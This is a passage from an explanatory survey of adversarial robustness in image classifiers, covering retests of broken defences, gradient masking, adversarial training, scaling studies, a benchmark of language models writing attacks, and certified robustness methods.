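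Defense-GAN, the defence that was only partially broken, replaces each digit with the closest image that a generative model can produce. The attack succeeded on 45% of images. Athalye and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist even among the images the model can produce, so a perfect version of the defence would have had no robustness. On their account, the practical version was harder to attack only because it did not always find the closest image.

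The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, which means training on freshly attacked inputs. The version by Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The retest did not refute its designers' claims.

### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs in reported results, all based on what an attacker is allowed to do. For example, a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a black-box attack should not do better. Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% under its designers' own white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model. The original results therefore already showed that robust accuracy was at most 67%, and the retest lowered it to 30%.

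Accuracy should also keep falling as the attacker's budget grows, and eventually reach zero. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can get more than one in ten right if ten classes are equally common. A 2019 paper proposing a defence based on error-correcting codes nevertheless reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget, and cited the decline in accuracy with increasing budget as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

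An attack with many steps should also beat a one-step attack, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. These checks can expose a bad evaluation, but passing them does not prove that a model is robust. Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may not catch every case of gradient masking.

### Thirteen more in 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech, and got past all of them. The researchers chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they did not choose them based on whether the attacks succeeded.

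The following figures are robust accuracies for some of the defences from the 2018 and 2020 retests.

| Defence | Data and ℓ∞ budget | Reported | Retested | Retested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans each image) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
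| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity (several networks trained to differ) | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup inference (each image blended with others) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 57% | 44% | Tramèr and colleagues |

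The ensemble-diversity result shows how much measured robustness can depend on an attack's settings. The designers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, and repeated runs of an attack similar to the boundary attack reduced it to zero. The defence did nothing obvious to mask gradients, and its robustness had been overestimated because the designers stopped the attack too early.

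The k-winners-take-all defence masked gradients on purpose. In each layer it kept only the largest activations and set the others to zero, so tiny changes to the input made the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of an image. Accuracy dropped to 0.16%, much lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The masking had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network had learned little about strong ones.

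Mixup inference was built on a network that already had 42.5% robust accuracy. Its designers tried an adaptive attack, but on an adversarially trained model it gave nearly the same results as an attack that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, because knowing about a defence should help an attacker considerably. Their attack removed almost all of the apparent gain.

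Asymmetrical adversarial training used one detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done everything right, and at first expected the defence to withstand their attacks. But the designers' own attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes without regard to the correct class. An attack can do that by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, trying to raise its score above all the others. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images. They doubted that further attacks would lower it much, since more steps and restarts lowered it by only one more percentage point.

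### A standard attack and a leaderboard

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. A month later, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which automates some of the work. It includes versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, so designers cannot choose a bad one. One version uses a loss that divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 20 leaves that ratio unchanged, so the masking in defensive distillation would not affect the loss. AutoAttack also includes an attack that looks for the smallest harmful change and a black-box attack that needs no gradients.

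Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. The RobustBench leaderboard then made these results comparable by testing submissions with the same attacks and budgets. It excludes models that have generally zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each input. The 2018 defences had masked their gradients in much the same ways. The leaderboard can also replace an AutoAttack score with a lower one if someone finds a better attack.

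Any fixed test becomes less informative once designers optimise for it. A team that tries fifty versions of a defence and keeps the one that scores highest against AutoAttack may, without intending to, have selected the version that best blocks its four attacks. Ordinary test sets have the same problem. Athalye and colleagues point out that an adaptive attack designed after the defence is finished serves as fresh test data.

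In 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, proposed a defence that gives a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. The defence did well under AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced perturbations that looked to people like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness. Later that year, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr showed that the randomness and the way of combining predictions masked the gradients. Using standard adaptive methods with perturbations of up to 8/255, they reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

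### Language models as attackers

If language models could write adaptive attacks, retests would take much less expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well they can do this. Carlini and colleagues started with more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them down to 211 diverse defences with public code, and tried to run each one. Most still did not work after a few hours, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from the 46 papers whose defences ran, plus 24 defences that experts had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. A model breaks a defence if its attack reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy within the usual budget.

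Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real implementations. Language models have become much better at programming since these two were released, so the scores are probably a poor guide to what current models can do.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly failed before it got to the attack. It converted 31 of the 51 real defences into a form it could run on image data, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. Other failures were conceptual. When a defence masked its gradients, Claude could take steps that made no progress, and it did not work out how to fix them. Giving it the published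 attack on a defence did not help much. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that a defence is ineffective, since they may have run some defences with poor settings.

### Bad tests or a hard problem

Tramèr and colleagues attribute the failures to how the designers tested their defences. They broke all thirteen with well-known techniques, using simpler attacks than the designers had tried. Missing code also made claims harder to check. Seven of the ten detectors from 2017 had no code available, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it, so anyone testing them had to rebuild them first.

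Bad evaluation may have slowed the field by drawing people towards ideas that did not work, but it was probably not the main obstacle. Better tests would mainly have stopped designers from claiming robustness that their models did not have. The retests found no defence that was stronger than people had thought. Most of the thirteen defences from 2020 did no better than an undefended baseline when attacked properly, and several made adversarial training worse. Testing practice also improved a great deal between 2017 and 2020, but this did not lead to a series of defences that held up.

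Defending a model is hard partly because a single working attack is enough to defeat it. The defences that survived retesting are better evidence of how hard the problem is, because their weaknesses cannot be blamed on bad tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and gives little protection under other threat models. It also notes that the proofs from randomised smoothing typically cover only changes smaller than the ones people fail to notice.

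## Adversarial training and its limits

Adversarial training attacks a network while it is still learning and trains it on the attacked images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this in 2014, using the one-step fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues replaced that attack with PGD in 2017, and their version is the one that held up when others retested it. They wrote training as a min-max problem, minimising the worst-case risk over the network's parameters θ:

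$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the originals. Each network update has four steps.

1. Take a small batch of labelled training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current network.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
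4. Adjust the parameters to lower this loss.

The next update needs new attacks, because the old ones target a network that has since changed.

Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, although the worst perturbation also depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network under PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

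Step 2 requires a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured this computation in forward passes, or single runs of the network from input to output. An ordinary update takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, one to compute the output and two to compute the gradient for the parameters. Each PGD step takes about two, so the ten steps now in common use take 20. The rest of the update takes seven in their setup, for a total of 27, nine times as many as an ordinary update.

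### Why this defence survived

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. It had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture had a clean accuracy of 95.2% and a robust accuracy of 3.5%. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by about 42 points and lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

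The results showed none of the usual signs of gradient masking. Stronger attacks lowered accuracy further, from 56.1% under the one-step attack to 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. Examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, which require less knowledge of the model, were less effective and left accuracy at 64.2%. RobustBench lists the model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points below the twenty-step PGD result.

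Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but the losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but conceded that a few isolated, far worse perturbations might exist. The small drop under AutoAttack fits that conjecture.

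The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method at large budgets, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that this attack produces but had no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although they were accurate after ordinary training.

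### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the robust error, which is the share of images that a model gets wrong under attack, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of images that the model misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share of images that it classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across a class boundary. A model with 95% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy has a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of 35%.

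Their training method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part:

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises any change in the answer under attack. The second term does not use the label. If the network gives the same probabilities before and after the attack, including 70% for "cat", the term is zero even if the picture shows a dog. It therefore also works on unlabelled images.

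The developer sets β, and a higher value puts more weight on stable answers. RobustBench lists the original TRADES model at 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. The best β depends on the network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by two points, while robust accuracy peaked at β = 3 and then fell slightly.

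### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training might lower clean accuracy because current methods are imperfect, or because accuracy and robustness conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that they conflict in a simple artificial setting. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label, for example, 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each very slightly correlated with the label.

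Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging them cancels most of the noise and gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift each one's average to 0.03 in the opposite direction, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, which the same attacker cannot reverse, has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

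Even with more training data, no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy here, because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. If the strong feature matches the label with probability p, a classifier with clean error e has a robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1−p). With p = 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

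Photographs may not resemble this setting. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes and found that even the closest pairs were about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could turn two images into the same picture only if they were within 0.063 of each other. A classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy on those images therefore exists in principle, although training may not find it.

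*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes much of the loss in clean accuracy to a shortage of data. It shows that in linear regression, adding perturbed copies of the training examples can increase the clean error even when one predictor fits both the original and perturbed data perfectly. With few examples, many predictors fit the training data, and the perturbed copies can lead training to one that does worse on new inputs. The paper proposes robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels unlabelled inputs and the robust model learns to match those labels on both the original and perturbed inputs. This removes the loss of clean accuracy in noiseless linear regression, and on CIFAR-10 it improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone.

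Pang and colleagues (2022) attributed the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy to the definition of robustness, which requires a model to give the same output for every input within the perturbation budget, even if the true class probabilities vary among those inputs. Their alternative definition made little practical difference. On RobustBench, their largest network has 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 88.54% and 64.20% for an earlier network of the same architecture that was also trained with one million synthetic images.

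The evidence suggests that too little training data causes much of the loss in clean accuracy. With the data and method fixed, clean accuracy falls as robust accuracy rises, as Robey (2024) found in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* by varying a trade-off parameter for two networks on CIFAR-10. But the best models of 2024 beat those of 2017 on both measures, and most of that improvement came with more training images.

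### More data and robust overfitting

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed why robustness might need more training examples. They studied two classes whose inputs scatter randomly around opposite averages. For example, an input might have 10,000 values, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5.

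A learner can use the values of a single example from the first class as the weights of a linear classifier. The score of a new input then averages 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. However, the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4. An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can therefore shift the score by about 20,000, which reverses nearly every answer. If the learner averages 100 examples, most of the noise cancels and the average size of a weight falls to about 1. The same attack then shifts the score by only about 5,000, too little to change the answer.

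In this setting, one training example can be enough for high accuracy on clean inputs, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no training method can avoid this gap.

A shortage of data also shows up during training. In ordinary training, developers can often continue long after the network fits its training images without harming test accuracy. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after developers first reduce the size of the parameter steps and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In this pattern, called robust overfitting, the network learns to resist attacks on particular training images in ways that do not carry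 over to new ones.

The simplest remedy is to set aside some training images, attack them regularly during training and keep the version of the network that does best on them. Rice and colleagues reported that stopping PGD training early in this way matched the gains of nearly all newer training methods, including TRADES. RobustBench lists their model at 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly above the 53.08% of TRADES, although their network was wider. Some of the apparent progress after 2017 may therefore have come from stopping training at a better time.

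### Real and synthetic images

The CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000 images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) added about 500,000 unlabelled photographs from a larger collection and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) measured the effect of extra photographs more cleanly by training the same architecture with and without them. The extra photographs raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

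Researchers then turned to synthetic images from generative models trained on the same 50,000 photographs. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million synthetic images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used half as many from a better generator and scored higher. The synthetic images contain no information from outside the original dataset, but they probably make it harder for the network to memorise individual pictures. The following CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench and use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or very slightly less.

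| Method | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Unlabeled Data* (2019) | about 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| *Generated Data* (2021) | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| *Better Diffusion Models* (2023) | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

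The networks also became larger over this period, so the table does not isolate the effect of data. Wu and colleagues kept the network fixed and varied the share of synthetic images. Their transformer reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD when trained on only the original photographs, and 94.4% clean and 73.8% robust accuracy when trained with nine synthetic images for every original. Transformers need more data than older image networks, so the effect is probably smaller for other architectures.

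### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained hundreds of networks and fitted a formula that predicts the test loss (the TRADES loss, which covers both clean and attacked images) from the number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, and a closer resemblance lowers E. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted most of the constants to 40 training runs, with eight networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and datasets of 5 to 100 million images. The formula then predicted the losses for two image generators they had left out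 of the fit.

The fit suggested that developers should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder was too large for its amount of training. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. The largest run used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack.

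Extending the curve predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This estimate extends the curve almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the study's largest run and covers only one family of networks and one training method. A better method could change it greatly. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that scaling up the 2024 method is impractical than that 90% is a permanent limit.

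To find out what caused the ceiling, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model had misclassified, as did GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can process images. The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, and did clearly better on the unaltered versions. If they had classified the other 7,371 attacked images and got them all right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%.

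Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning the attack had left no recognisable example of the labelled class. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced something that most of the people assigned to the same wrong class as the network did. In the others, it had made the object too unclear to recognise.

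The usual perturbation budget is supposed to be too small to change an image's true label, but by this count it could do so for about 7% of the test set. This is consistent with the measurements of Yang and colleagues, which show that actual CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie far apart. Those measurements do not show that every possible image near a picture of a horse still looks like a horse.

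The study was small, and its participants were not independent of the research. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so some are hard to recognise even without an attack. Invalid images may explain much of the predicted ceiling, but only 28% of the model's failures. Excluding them raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. That leaves a gap of 17 points on images that people can mostly still recognise.

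### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, in a separate column, the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found. As of April 2026, the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues still had the highest figure in the second column for CIFAR-10, at 73.71%. A model from *Better Diffusion Models* had the highest for CIFAR-100, at 42.66%.

The choice of column matters for models that use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after adversarial training by suppressing small variations in its internal features around their average. Adding MeanSparse to the CIFAR-100 leader appeared to raise robust accuracy to 44.78%. RobustBench reports that this fell to 42.25% under a version of PGD with backward pass differentiable approximation, the method that Athalye and colleagues used on thermometer encoding. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse appeared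 to raise the leading model to 75.28%, and the same kind of attack lowered that to 73.10%. Both retested figures are slightly below those of the networks without MeanSparse, so the apparent gains came from masking gradients.

Wu and colleagues reported higher figures for their largest vision transformer, 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. RobustBench did not list the model in April 2026. The method is ordinary adversarial training with no added step that would obviously mask gradients, so the figures are plausible, but they come from the designers' own tests.

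Larger image datasets have also improved robustness on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported that adversarial training on a web dataset of more than a billion images raised the record for ℓ∞ robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.4 percentage points.

### How much clean accuracy the defences cost

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy but not what ordinary training would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinarily trained models on the same datasets. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

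| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Compared with the best ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Comparing with the best ordinary model overstates how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses, because the best models often have newer architectures and far more training data. Comparing similar architectures is fairer, but 94 of the 184 baselines in that column are proxies. For example, Bunzel found no published clean accuracy for one large network common in robustness research and used the accuracy of a smaller, related network. The last column avoids proxies but covers few models outside ImageNet.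 Two figure captions in *VanillaBench* give ranges that conflict with its tables. Its ranking also puts MeanSparse first because it uses the AutoAttack scores from before the retests.

The averages also include many old models. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had clean accuracy about eight points lower than with ordinary training. One of the networks in *Better Diffusion Models* has 92.4% clean accuracy, 3.6 points below the 96.0% for the same architecture with ordinary training. But the robust network had 20 million synthetic images to learn from, while the ordinary one had none. If synthetic images would have helped the ordinary network too, adversarial training lowers accuracy by more than 3.6 points.

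## Proofs of robustness

A better attack could still lower the 73.71% robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. After many tested defences had failed, some researchers began to look for guarantees instead. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes this work as an attempt to escape a cat-and-mouse game between defences and attacks.

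A certificate for an image is a proof that no change within a stated distance, called the certified radius, alters the model's prediction. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate only guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer for nearby images. They also distinguish robust models from certifiable ones. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the class boundary, but that distance may be tiny. Conversely, a network can be hard to fool even if no one can prove that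 it is.

### Bounding the output of a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) follows the whole range of allowed inputs through a network, one layer at a time. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are both 0 for a particular image, and an attacker may change each by at most 1. Two neurons compute

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$$

and the correct class leads the only other class by m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. The lead is 2.5 for the unaltered image. The prediction is safe if m stays above zero for every allowed change.

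1. Each input lies between −1 and 1.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ therefore lies between −2 and 2, and so does the difference x₁ − x₂.
3. Each neuron replaces negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2.
4. The lead m is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.

This bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the image, even though the prediction is safe. The first neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1, and the second only if x₂ = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. IBP doesn't detect this because it computes a separate range for each neuron, without accounting for how the neurons depend on the same inputs. But IBP is fast, since its bounds take only two forward passes, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019).

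A linear relaxation keeps track of some of that dependence. For an input a between −2 and 2, max(0, a) never rises above the straight line a/2 + 1. Applying this line to both neurons gives

$$h_1+h_2\le \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1=x_1+2\le 3$$

The x₂ terms cancel, and the lower bound on m rises from −1.5 to −0.5. This is better but still inconclusive.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases in which the neurons are simpler. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2. If x₁ + x₂ is positive and x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 2. If x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. In all three cases m is at least 0.5, and the cases cover every allowed input, so the image now has a certificate.

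The example needed three cases, but each neuron whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases. Thirty such neurons could produce more than a billion. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, avoids many of them by dropping any case as soon as its bound is positive. It can't always avoid this growth, because exact verification of networks with this kind of neuron is NP-complete.

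The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. According to its developers' description, reproduced in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), the program adjusts its bounding lines by gradient ascent to make the bounds as tight as possible. It also builds the conditions of each branch-and-bound case into the bounds.

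### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Verifiers do poorly on networks that were not trained for verification. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, adversarially trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network that had 42.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. When they ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images with a limit of 1,000 seconds, it verified none of them. Ten images are too few to estimate certified accuracy, but the result shows that a verifier may prove far less robustness than attacks suggest.

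Certified training includes the bounds in the training loss. With IBP, the loss is computed from the worst combination of scores inside the final intervals, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas the PGD attack in adversarial training gives a lower bound. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that although interval bounds can be loose for general networks, training can adapt a network to make them tight. The method needs a careful schedule that gradually introduces the interval loss and the full perturbation budget.

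Certified training with linear relaxations has consistently done worse than training with intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues cite research attributing this to discontinuities in the tighter bounds, which make the loss harder to minimise. The best recent methods therefore combine interval bounds with adversarial training and use the tighter bounds only for verification afterwards.

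Melis and colleagues trained a new network to match the class probabilities of their adversarially trained one on attacked images while minimising the interval loss. At 8/255, it had 53.7% clean accuracy, 36.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy was less than one point below robust accuracy, so loose proofs explain almost none of the gap to 73.71%. Most of the gap comes from training a network that a verifier can handle, using a small architecture and not having hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

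### What verifiers can handle

Researchers have compared verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool gets ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, and α,β-CROWN came first.

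In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had been shown to work beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (outputs of individual neurons). The 2026 benchmarks included a vision transformer and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters in its standard form. Verifiers have improved, but a network's parameter count is a poor predictor of whether they will succeed. They can work on a large network when the perturbation budget is small, because few neurons are left undecided, and can fail on a seven-layer network when the budget is large.

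The competition has also had to address rounding errors. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle every borderline case, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks compute with rounded numbers.

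### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Designers can avoid most of this search by limiting how fast a network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Suppose L is 1 and the top two class scores are 3 and 2. To close the gap of 1 with the smallest move, an attacker has to lower the first score by 0.5 and raise the second by 0.5, which is a Euclidean distance of about 0.71. The input must move at least as far, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.71. In general,

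$$\text{radius}=\frac{\text{lead of the top class}}{L\sqrt2}$$

Computing the certificate takes one forward pass, but obtaining a small Lipschitz constant L is difficult. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid bound, but if each of twenty layers can double a distance, the bound is about a million and the certified radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build layers with a constant of 1, usually from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They also train the network to give the top class a large lead over the runner-up, because small leads produce certified radii that are correct but close to zero.

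These constraints have kept such networks small and relatively inaccurate. Attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced convolutions with shifts of features between neighbouring positions and updated the orthogonal matrices directly. This let them train networks with up to two billion parameters, and certified accuracy on ImageNet kept rising as the networks grew.

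### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, without requiring knowledge of the network's internal structure. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most common answer.

Suppose f gives class A with probability at least p_A under this noise, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

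$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

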